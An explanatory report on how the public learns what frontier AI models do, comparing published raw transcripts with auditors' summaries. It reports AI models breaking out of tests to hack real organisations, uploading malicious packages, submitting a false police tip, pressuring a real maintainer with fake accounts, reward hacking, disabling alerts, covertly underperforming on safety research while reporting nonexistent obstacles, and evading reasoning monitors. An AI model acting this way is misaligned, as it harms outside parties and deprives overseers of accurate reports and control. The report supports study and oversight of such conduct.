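# Publishing Raw AI Model Outputs or Relying on Independent Auditors' Summaries

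## How does the public learn what a frontier AI model does?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of the testing happens on internal systems that outsiders never see. Anyone can chat with a released model and see how it behaves there. But to learn how it behaves across thousands of tests, or what an unreleased model did inside the company, the public depends mainly on two channels. The developer can publish the model's outputs word for word, or an outside organisation can examine material that stays private and publish a summary of what it found.

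### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives a model a task and scores the result. Evaluations now often test models as agents, which means that software called a harness or scaffold lets the model use tools such as a web browser or a command line, shows it the results, and lets it act again, sometimes for thousands of steps. One attempt at a task is called a run, or a "trial" in Anthropic's guide to building evaluations, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A model's outputs vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how often the model does something, and testers repeat the same task many times.

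The full record of a run is its transcript, also called a log, trace or trajectory. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide it into inputs (the task, the rules and the available tools), execution (the loop of reasoning, tool calls and results) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). A reader may need all three parts. Without the agent's instructions, for instance, nobody can tell whether it cheated. Raw output is what the model produced, with no selection, paraphrase or editing within the record.

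Even a complete transcript can differ from what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its run by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but a tester has to check the airline's database to find out whether the reservation exists.

The chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts. Users of commercial products often see only a summary of it, but investigators want the original because it tends to show what a model intends before the model acts. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. The answer was the same as it would have been without that reasoning, so a tester who saw only the answer would not have known that the model had considered underperforming.

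Developers describe a model's abilities, risks and tests in a system card, usually published at release. The developer writes the card, though it often includes a few lines on tests by outsiders. Details of how testers reached the results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

An auditor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or practices. People in the field also say "evaluator" or "assessor", though some distinguish the terms. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or a company, and "audit" for a systematic examination that can involve both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes assessors who check the developer's own tests, apply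 different methods of their own, or supply expertise the developer lacks. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes audits before release from monitoring during use and from the investigation of incidents afterwards. The public usually sees an audit summary of this work, which describes evidence that mostly stays private.

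### From log to newspaper

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an unreleased coding agent in 10,000 runs. In 140 of them, the agent fails to fix a bug and instead rewrites the test that checks the fix, so the run counts as a success.

Unless an auditor runs its own tests, the developer decides what the harness records about each run and how long to keep those records, however the findings later reach the public. Keeping good records takes some effort. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may be scattered across the test, the scaffold and the model provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent was given.

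No team reads 10,000 long transcripts from end to end, so staff select from them by describing the conduct they are looking for and having another AI model scan for it. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents such tools as a way for evaluators to find cheating in large numbers of transcripts. What the scan finds depends on how staff describe the conduct. A scan for edits to test files will find the 140 runs, but a scan for help with weapons will miss all of them. When a developer publishes raw outputs, its staff choose both what to search for and which few runs to publish. In an audit, the auditor chooses what to look for, but usually only within the transcripts the developer has handed over.

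The next step is interpretation. The agent may have cheated, or its instructions may have allowed it to correct faulty tests. Raw outputs let each reader judge this, with the developer's commentary alongside, whereas an auditor makes the judgement and publishes the result. Such judgements can change a finding substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had scored through a shortcut instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

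The developer approves the text of a system card or a set of published transcripts, and may also approve an audit summary. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it reviews and approves outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its contract excerpts class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information. Under those terms, an auditor who found the 140 runs would need OpenAI's written permission to publish any part of them before the model's release. Other developers may agree to different terms, and evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include or leave out.

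By the time the finding is in a newspaper, 10,000 runs have been reduced to a sentence such as "AI agent cheated on its tests" or "auditor rates risk as low". A sceptical reader who checks the journalist's source can read the agent's own words if the developer published transcripts, but only the auditor's account if the source is an audit summary.

### The scale between full logs and a bare conclusion

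"Raw" and "summary" are the two ends of a scale, and most publications fall somewhere between them. The invented case could reach the public in any of these forms:

| What the public gets | In the invented case | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | All 10,000 transcripts | The count, the reading of each run, and conduct nobody searched for |
| Random sample | 200 transcripts drawn by lot | The approximate rate |
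| Chosen excerpts | Three passages in which the agent rewrites a test | That it happened, and in what words |
| Paraphrase | "The agent reasoned that changing the test would be quicker" | Very little, since the wording is the writer's |
| Statistics | "1.4% of runs" | Whether the figure fits other published figures |
| Bare conclusion | "The risk is low" | Nothing |

The order runs from closest to the record to furthest from it, not from most to least useful. Authentic excerpts can still leave a reader unable to tell whether the agent did this three times or three thousand. The percentage gives the frequency but hides what the tester counted as a case. A random sample lets readers estimate the frequency and see some of the cases, but which cases it includes, if any, depends on chance. A sample of 200 transcripts would contain about three of the 140 runs on average, and roughly 6% of such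 samples would contain none.

Publications fall all along this scale. The public leaderboards for SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, two tests of coding agents, have begun to release logs alongside scores, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Near the other end is Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low". On the separate risk of AI speeding up AI research, the card's summary covers METR's outside testing in one sentence, which says the findings were consistent with the company's assessment. The meaning of such a short conclusion can depend on a single word. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very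 low" (Anthropic, 2026). People who read only the summary got the wrong rating and had no way to notice the error.

A single document can also mix raw outputs with summary. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI limited it to thirty verbatim snippets of chain of thought, so it paraphrases others. OpenAI also removed some of its figures.

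### Two positions

This question became pressing on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody outside the company could have learned of its conduct by using a product. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival company, called for a detailed transcript, and others called for fuller disclosure. OpenAI promised a report and a review with external advisers, and METR's investigation followed in August. Researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. This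 raw output had reached the public through neither OpenAI's report nor METR's investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the discovery renewed scrutiny of how open AI companies are about their models' failures. In a letter to OpenAI, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had restricted the auditors' access. On September 29, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

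Some people argue that outsiders can check a claim only if they can see the outputs. Before the hack, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". In its report, a company explains what it believes happened. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, points out that researchers could use the agents' traces to reconstruct the sequence of events for themselves, once someone had removed passwords and details of exploitable flaws. In one example of such checking, Kirgis and colleagues went through logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents play customer-service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all five attempts. Excluding the faulty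 tasks raised the average across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Another team had already found many of the same faults, a cross-check that is possible only when more than one team can examine the material.

The opposing view is that only an expert with wide access can say what the outputs mean. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and the rest take expertise to interpret. Public information seldom shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Transcripts also leave out some things that matter, such as how well a company guards its models against theft or how it decides that a model is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues compare AI auditors to financial auditors, who inspect a company's private records and publish conclusions that investors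 can use without seeing those records. Several of the paper's authors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that assess AI, though this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

The two positions overlap, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, is an author of both papers. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that logs are enough, and they accept redaction and restricted access where privacy or trade secrets are at stake. Brundage and colleagues think companies could and should publish more than they do. The remaining disagreement is about whom the public has to trust. With full logs or a truly random sample, readers would not have to trust the developer's choice of examples, though most would still need help to understand the material. If the developer picks three excerpts, readers have to trust it almost as much as before. With an audit, they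 have to trust the auditor, who relies on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically feasible.

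## Which outputs do developers publish, and why do they hold the rest back?

Developers publish a great deal about their models but include very little of the models' output. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages. Such cards are mostly scores, charts and the company's commentary, with a few excerpts that staff picked to illustrate a finding.

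Developers sometimes withhold test results as well as raw outputs. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that gave the model a chance to attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had repeatedly written that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there as a guide to real situations. That is a fair reason to distrust the scores but a weaker one for withholding the transcripts, which would have let outsiders see how clearly the model wrote that it suspected a test and what it did anyway.

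Developers tend to publish longer records alongside research or after an incident. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, and included prompts and transcripts from an automated audit in an appendix. Its researchers also publish case studies of behavior such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, because Anthropic wants concrete examples of threats that otherwise stay abstract.

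In September 2026, Anthropic released the transcript of a real attack. It had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into other organisations' systems in four incidents. The transcript is from the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, then used credentials from a computer that had installed it to enter a security vendor's database. The example is unflattering, but it is a single transcript. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic had searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others like them.

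Outside testers often publish more than developers do. Stanford's HELM, a collection of tests for language models, publishes all its prompts, outputs and scoring, according to Truong, Wang and colleagues in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The research group Epoch AI publishes logs from its benchmark runs, and METR has released a dataset of agent transcripts called MALT. But outside testers can record outputs only from models they have access to, under conditions they set up themselves.

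### Reasoning that users cannot read

Commercial products often replace the chain of thought with a brief summary, which deprives users of useful detail, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*. Programmers who connect their own software to a model may instead receive the reasoning as an encrypted block that they cannot read. Their software stores the block and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

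If a firm's agent deletes a customer's records, the firm may have a log of every command but hold the agent's reasoning only as an unreadable block. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) points out that this hidden reasoning is also a privacy problem, because it may include personal information or passwords that the usual tools for scrubbing logs cannot find there.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the model itself, so researchers can run it on their own machines, record everything it writes, including the chain of thought, and repeat the run as many times as they like without anyone's approval. But they can't use the released model to recover what earlier versions did during development. For example, one of Anthropic's four break-ins involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so researchers could not have reproduced that run even if Anthropic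 had let them download the finished model.

### Three model reports against a checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how much companies explain about their testing when they publish only results. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, as described in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports all date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. The paper compares each with STREAM, a reporting standard that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write and that came out after the reports.

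STREAM has 28 criteria, such as how many questions a test contained, who graded the answers and how human experts scored. Some are alternatives, with one set for human graders and another for automatic ones, and the paper's total is 23. Two of the three researchers usually marked each test separately, though only one did the first marking for Gemini. All three then settled the disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object.

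| Report | Criteria met at least in part | Something readers got | Something readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test | Confidence intervals for that test |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on a virology test | What kind of question its private bioweapons test asked |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Confidence intervals for a virology test | Human scores on that test |

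The gaps could change what readers concluded from the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed modest progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later ran both models on a harder version that required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, but few readers could have guessed that the easier version might hide an improvement.

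Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, so the companies could improve by copying one another. None met the other seven. Reed and colleagues single out three of these. No company gave an example question, and none fully described its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and numbers of attempts that testers use to get a model's best performance. None said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about the danger.

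The missing examples are the most relevant to raw outputs. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps for making them usable, but didn't make clear whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Publishing one question and its answer, with the pathogen's name redacted if necessary, would have shown which.

This comparison covered only three reports on one type of test in one area of risk, and the marking involved judgement. It is also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already becoming more detailed.

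Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made a harsher criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that companies published strong capability results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. The model did well on one, which OpenAI said was nearing saturation, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and did not explain why it judged the model to be below that threshold.

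Stein-Perlman also suspected that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were. Outside researchers raised a Meta model's score on some hacking tests from 5% to 100% by running the tests better. Google DeepMind once recalculated a result to allow several attempts, and it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. He called his examples cherry-picked, because outsiders had too little information to do anything systematic.

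Companies can answer some of these objections. Anthropic had warned that one of the criticised low scores was not directly comparable with METR's. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole instead of setting a pass mark beforehand, though they would still like to see an indicative one. Transcripts would help with only half of the complaint. Readers could learn from them whether a model gave up early, lacked a tool or put a correct answer in the wrong format, but not why a company considers a given score safe, which its staff would have to explain in writing.

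Transcripts also need a label stating which safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that results can mislead when they cover a model only before or only after the developer adds safeguards, and that companies rarely test both versions. A shocking transcript may come from a version without safeguards that no customer could use. When safeguards were on, a reassuring transcript may depend on a filter that someone later bypasses.

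### The case for withholding

Some material justifies withholding whole transcripts from the public, especially users' private conversations and detailed work on weapons. The other common reasons justify withholding only particular passages or large quantities of text, or withholding transcripts for a limited time.

The trade secrets in a transcript are mostly in its inputs. A developer's instructions to its agent and its elicitation methods may be worth money to a competitor. The developer can remove them and publish only the model's replies, but this makes it harder for readers to judge whether the agent cheated. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer publish what it can about its elicitation methods and show the rest to an independent party, who then states publicly whether the work followed good practice. The need to keep an unreleased model secret is a reason to delay publication,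 and much of that need ends when the model is released.

The strongest commercial argument for withholding outputs is that competitors could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on a stronger model's reasoning can match it, and occasionally surpass it, at a fraction of the cost. A developer that published all its reasoning logs would give competitors something expensive to produce. But the risk grows with the amount published. One transcript of a break-in is of little use for training a rival, so the worry about copying can hardly explain by itself a limit as tight as the thirty snippets of reasoning that OpenAI allowed METR.

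It is also uncertain how well secrecy works. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) tests whether rivals can copy a model's reasoning ability from only its answers or short summaries, and its title suggests that they can. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that the encrypted blocks also have weaknesses.

Researchers have looked for ways to publish a model's reasoning in a form that people can use but rivals cannot use to train their own models. Ding and colleagues remove the model's talk to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions, which keeps the information but makes the text much less useful for training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters the sentences that matter most to the reasoning, so that a model trained on the result learns badly. A rewritten version may be enough for a customer who wants to follow a calculation, but it is close to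 useless for an investigator. It might leave out self-talk such as the o3 model's deliberation about whether to underperform on a test, and nobody should accept a text as evidence when its publisher has deliberately altered it at the crucial points.

The risk of helping attackers is a serious reason to withhold a transcript that contains working instructions. Details of a software flaw become less dangerous once the owner has fixed it, so they can be published later. Biological weapons have no comparably quick fix, so if a model has written a usable protocol for one, a developer may be right to withhold the transcript permanently. STREAM gives credit for sensitive details that a company leaves out, as long as a third party attests to them. The same risk does not justify withholding the number of questions, a human expert's score or a harmless sample.

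Companies should not publish people's conversations with a chatbot without their consent. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold tests, where the customers and their problems are usually invented, but tests can involve real data when an agent has access to the open internet. In another of Anthropic's break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data in bulk, which someone would have to remove before publication. One person can redact one transcript but not millions, and automated redaction will miss things. The work of redaction is therefore a decent reason not to publish entire archives, but a poor reason to withhold the record of a known incident.

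Another reason to hold material back is that publishing test questions can spoil them. Models train on much of the internet, so a published question may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then answer it from memory. Truong and colleagues cite a trial in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from a competition website and none of ten recent ones. They propose keeping a test's questions and answer keys private while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so, much as the SAT, the American college admission test, does.

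Secrecy has a drawback here too, as they acknowledge, because a private test's owner may have commercial ties to the companies it ranks. The secrecy is also incomplete, since testers have to send their questions to the developer's servers to test a proprietary model. Publishing a single example does little damage, and once a test is no longer used, most of the reason for hiding its transcripts is gone.

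In 2023, many people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI had a different worry: that detailed accounts of what agents could do would attract investment and show researchers what to improve. When METR, then called ARC Evals, described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that year, it published no transcripts. Those in favor of sharing them argued that people who build models already have a good sense of their abilities, so the evidence mostly informs everyone else, including governments. They also argued that developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and that money and computing power drove progress more than detailed knowledge of where agents failed.

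This rested on rough guesses, along with a hope that agents would become as useful as humans before they cheated seriously. Later events have made that hope look less realistic. The point about underestimation is better supported, because Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed.

### Claude on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a further set of incidents, this time without an outside investigation. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four kinds of conduct: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried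 to break into government websites* reports that staff found the cases in a review of transcripts that began in July, after the attack on Hugging Face.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms.

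Readers thus learned which model had acted, what its task was and some of its exact words. Anthropic also disclosed that it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such conduct. It reported that its new blocking tools stopped every known case when tested on them.

They had to take other parts of the account on trust. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it normally would, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, but the missing detail makes it hard to check the company's judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Some details did appear in the press. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article that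 draws on Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, and that nobody processed them because they were all incomplete.

In Philadelphia, by contrast, the police could check for themselves. They found the tip in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). So the impact was indeed small, because a spam filter caught the tip.

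An explanation of a model's behavior is harder to check than the behavior's impact. From the transcript, Anthropic judged that Haiku had been producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but added that further analysis might change its view. That caution was wise, because Anthropic had recently had to revise its explanation of the break-ins. In July, it described three break-ins and said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong, since it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When staff reran Mythos 5 from points within its transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real, the model generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Outsiders can test the new interpretation of Mythos 5 against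 the published transcript. For the October cases, they have too little of the record to decide between the company's description of the conduct as mild and an Engadget headline about attempts to break into government websites.

The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 had passed before Anthropic discovered it, so a rule requiring prompt reporting would have shortened the delay by nine days at most. On the day the report came out, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government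 sites and fake police tip*.

A company can notify people only about what it has found. An AI expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspected that the leading companies had had other incidents that went undetected or undisclosed. Anthropic had already overlooked one incident at first. Its July search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch in which the models also had internet access. Staff found the fourth break-in in that batch in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

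## How can authentic raw outputs mislead?

A developer that searched thoroughly and published honestly could still give the public a false impression. Even if every released transcript is complete and unaltered, with no records falsified by the agents themselves, readers can misjudge how often the model behaves as shown, what triggered the behavior and why the model acted that way. Most readers will also know the transcripts only from someone else's account.

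### Twenty genuine transcripts

Authentic outputs can mislead through a selection effect, a false impression created by the choice of true examples. Suppose a model deceives someone in 50 of 10,000 test runs (0.5%), and the developer publishes 20 transcripts. The model would appear to lie every time if staff picked all 20 from those 50 runs, and never if they picked them from the other 9,950. An expert who checked the transcripts for tampering would find none in either case, because every transcript is authentic.

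Random choice removes the bias, but 20 transcripts are too few to reveal something this rare. Each has a 99.5% chance of containing no deception, so the chance that all 20 are clean is about 90% (0.995^20). About 9% of such samples would contain exactly one deceptive run, and a reader who took the sample as representative would put the rate at 5%, ten times too high. The developer would have to publish nearly 600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50.

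The developer could print "50 of 10,000" beside the transcripts, which would correct either impression. But the count will be too low if the search misses cases. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had tested five leading models in 475 runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). UK AISI used an AI monitor to help find the cases, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

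Later that month the institute had a serious incident of its own while testing seven models on simulated corporate networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted outside the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer of a real software project for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

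Nobody could tell from that transcript alone whether the attack was a fluke. Anthropic later restarted several models from one point in it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. So the attack was typical of Mythos 5 once it had reached that point, but the replays didn't measure how often it would get there.

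*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), for which UK AISI also ran replays, includes two passages of the models' reasoning. A note says they were cherry-picked "for clarity" from a few random examples that the team's classifier had flagged. Any developer could easily add a similar note.

### What was going on around the run

A transcript may also record a fault in the test that someone who reads only a few transcripts may miss. The best evidence comes from UK AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts from its own tests. It had tested nine models from two developers, all released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking exercises in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each exercise, with five tools, including a command line and a tool for submitting the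 answer. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right answer, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. Staff then read a sample of failed attempts, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched them for telltale phrases, and had another AI model label the messages in some transcripts.

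They found that one model, which UK AISI calls B4, had often not tried to do the tasks. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The newer model, B5, triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts.

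Other models engaged with the exercises and then gave up. On ten exercises they had failed, three older models wrote in 20% to 60% of their messages that the task was impossible, that they needed more information or that the user should do the work. Those three also used a tool in fewer than three quarters of their messages, although they were supposed to use one in every message. Two models reasoned very little, even though staff had set their reasoning to "high".

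The review changed what UK AISI could claim, but not the scores. The institute could no longer treat B4's failures as a sign of inability, since B4 had not attempted about a third of the work and might have scored much higher if it had. The institute did not rerun the tests, so it did not know whether repairs would have raised any model's score. It recommended that evaluators publish the results of such checks alongside their scores.

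This is a good argument for keeping and studying transcripts, because none of it was visible in the scores alone, but a weaker one for publishing a handful of them. A reader could conclude from three of B4's refusals that the model was admirably cautious, or from its failure alone that it was bad at hacking. Staff noticed the fault because they had every transcript and knew what each tool was for.

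Raw outputs can also leave out what people did before the run began. In the most striking case from UK AISI's cheating study, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. UK AISI had accidentally made that test impossible to solve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts. A user had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent thought this covered the alerts too. Without the user's instruction, the transcript would look like an agent trying to escape supervision.

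Similar transcripts can also have different causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's models were running without their cyber safeguards both in the break-ins it disclosed in July and in the UK incident. But UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the transcript of the UK incident points to a decision about what to allow, while those of the break-ins point to a badly configured test.

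The impossible test explains why the model looked for another way in, but it doesn't make the conduct harmless. UK AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Readers need to know the test was impossible to work out which part of the failure was the testers' fault.

### Why the model acted

Even with the full context, a model's own words may not reveal why it did something. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

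*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues tested whether two models would acknowledge a hint they had been given. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints as a shortcut to reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Training method predicted how often a model acknowledged hints better than model size did, so some developers' transcripts may be a much better guide than others' to why a model gave its answer.

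Young's results are also a reason to publish models' reasoning as well as their answers. By a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. A developer that withholds the reasoning therefore removes much of the available evidence.

Some researchers think these experiments make chains of thought look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from experiments with small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that checking for particular words can mislead. An incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false, but it may leave out what an investigator needs to know about why an agent attacked someone.

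A more practical reply is that reasoning text stays informative on hard tasks. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so it can leave the hint out of its reasoning and still answer. On a task that takes long planning, it needs the written steps, and its plans tend to appear in them. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can help people detect dangerous conduct even if it isn't an exact account of what happens inside the model. UK AISI's tests of late 2026 offer some support. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that recent models had become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

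But models are becoming able to do harder tasks without written working. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

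Evidence from agents at work is less reassuring than the reply suggests. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. They then gave it matched programming tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, so reading it did not settle why the model did worse. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model found the tasks sketchy but did not want to refuse outright.

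Järviniemi and colleagues tested Mythos 5's stated reasons by experiment. In the July incident, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If that belief explained the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

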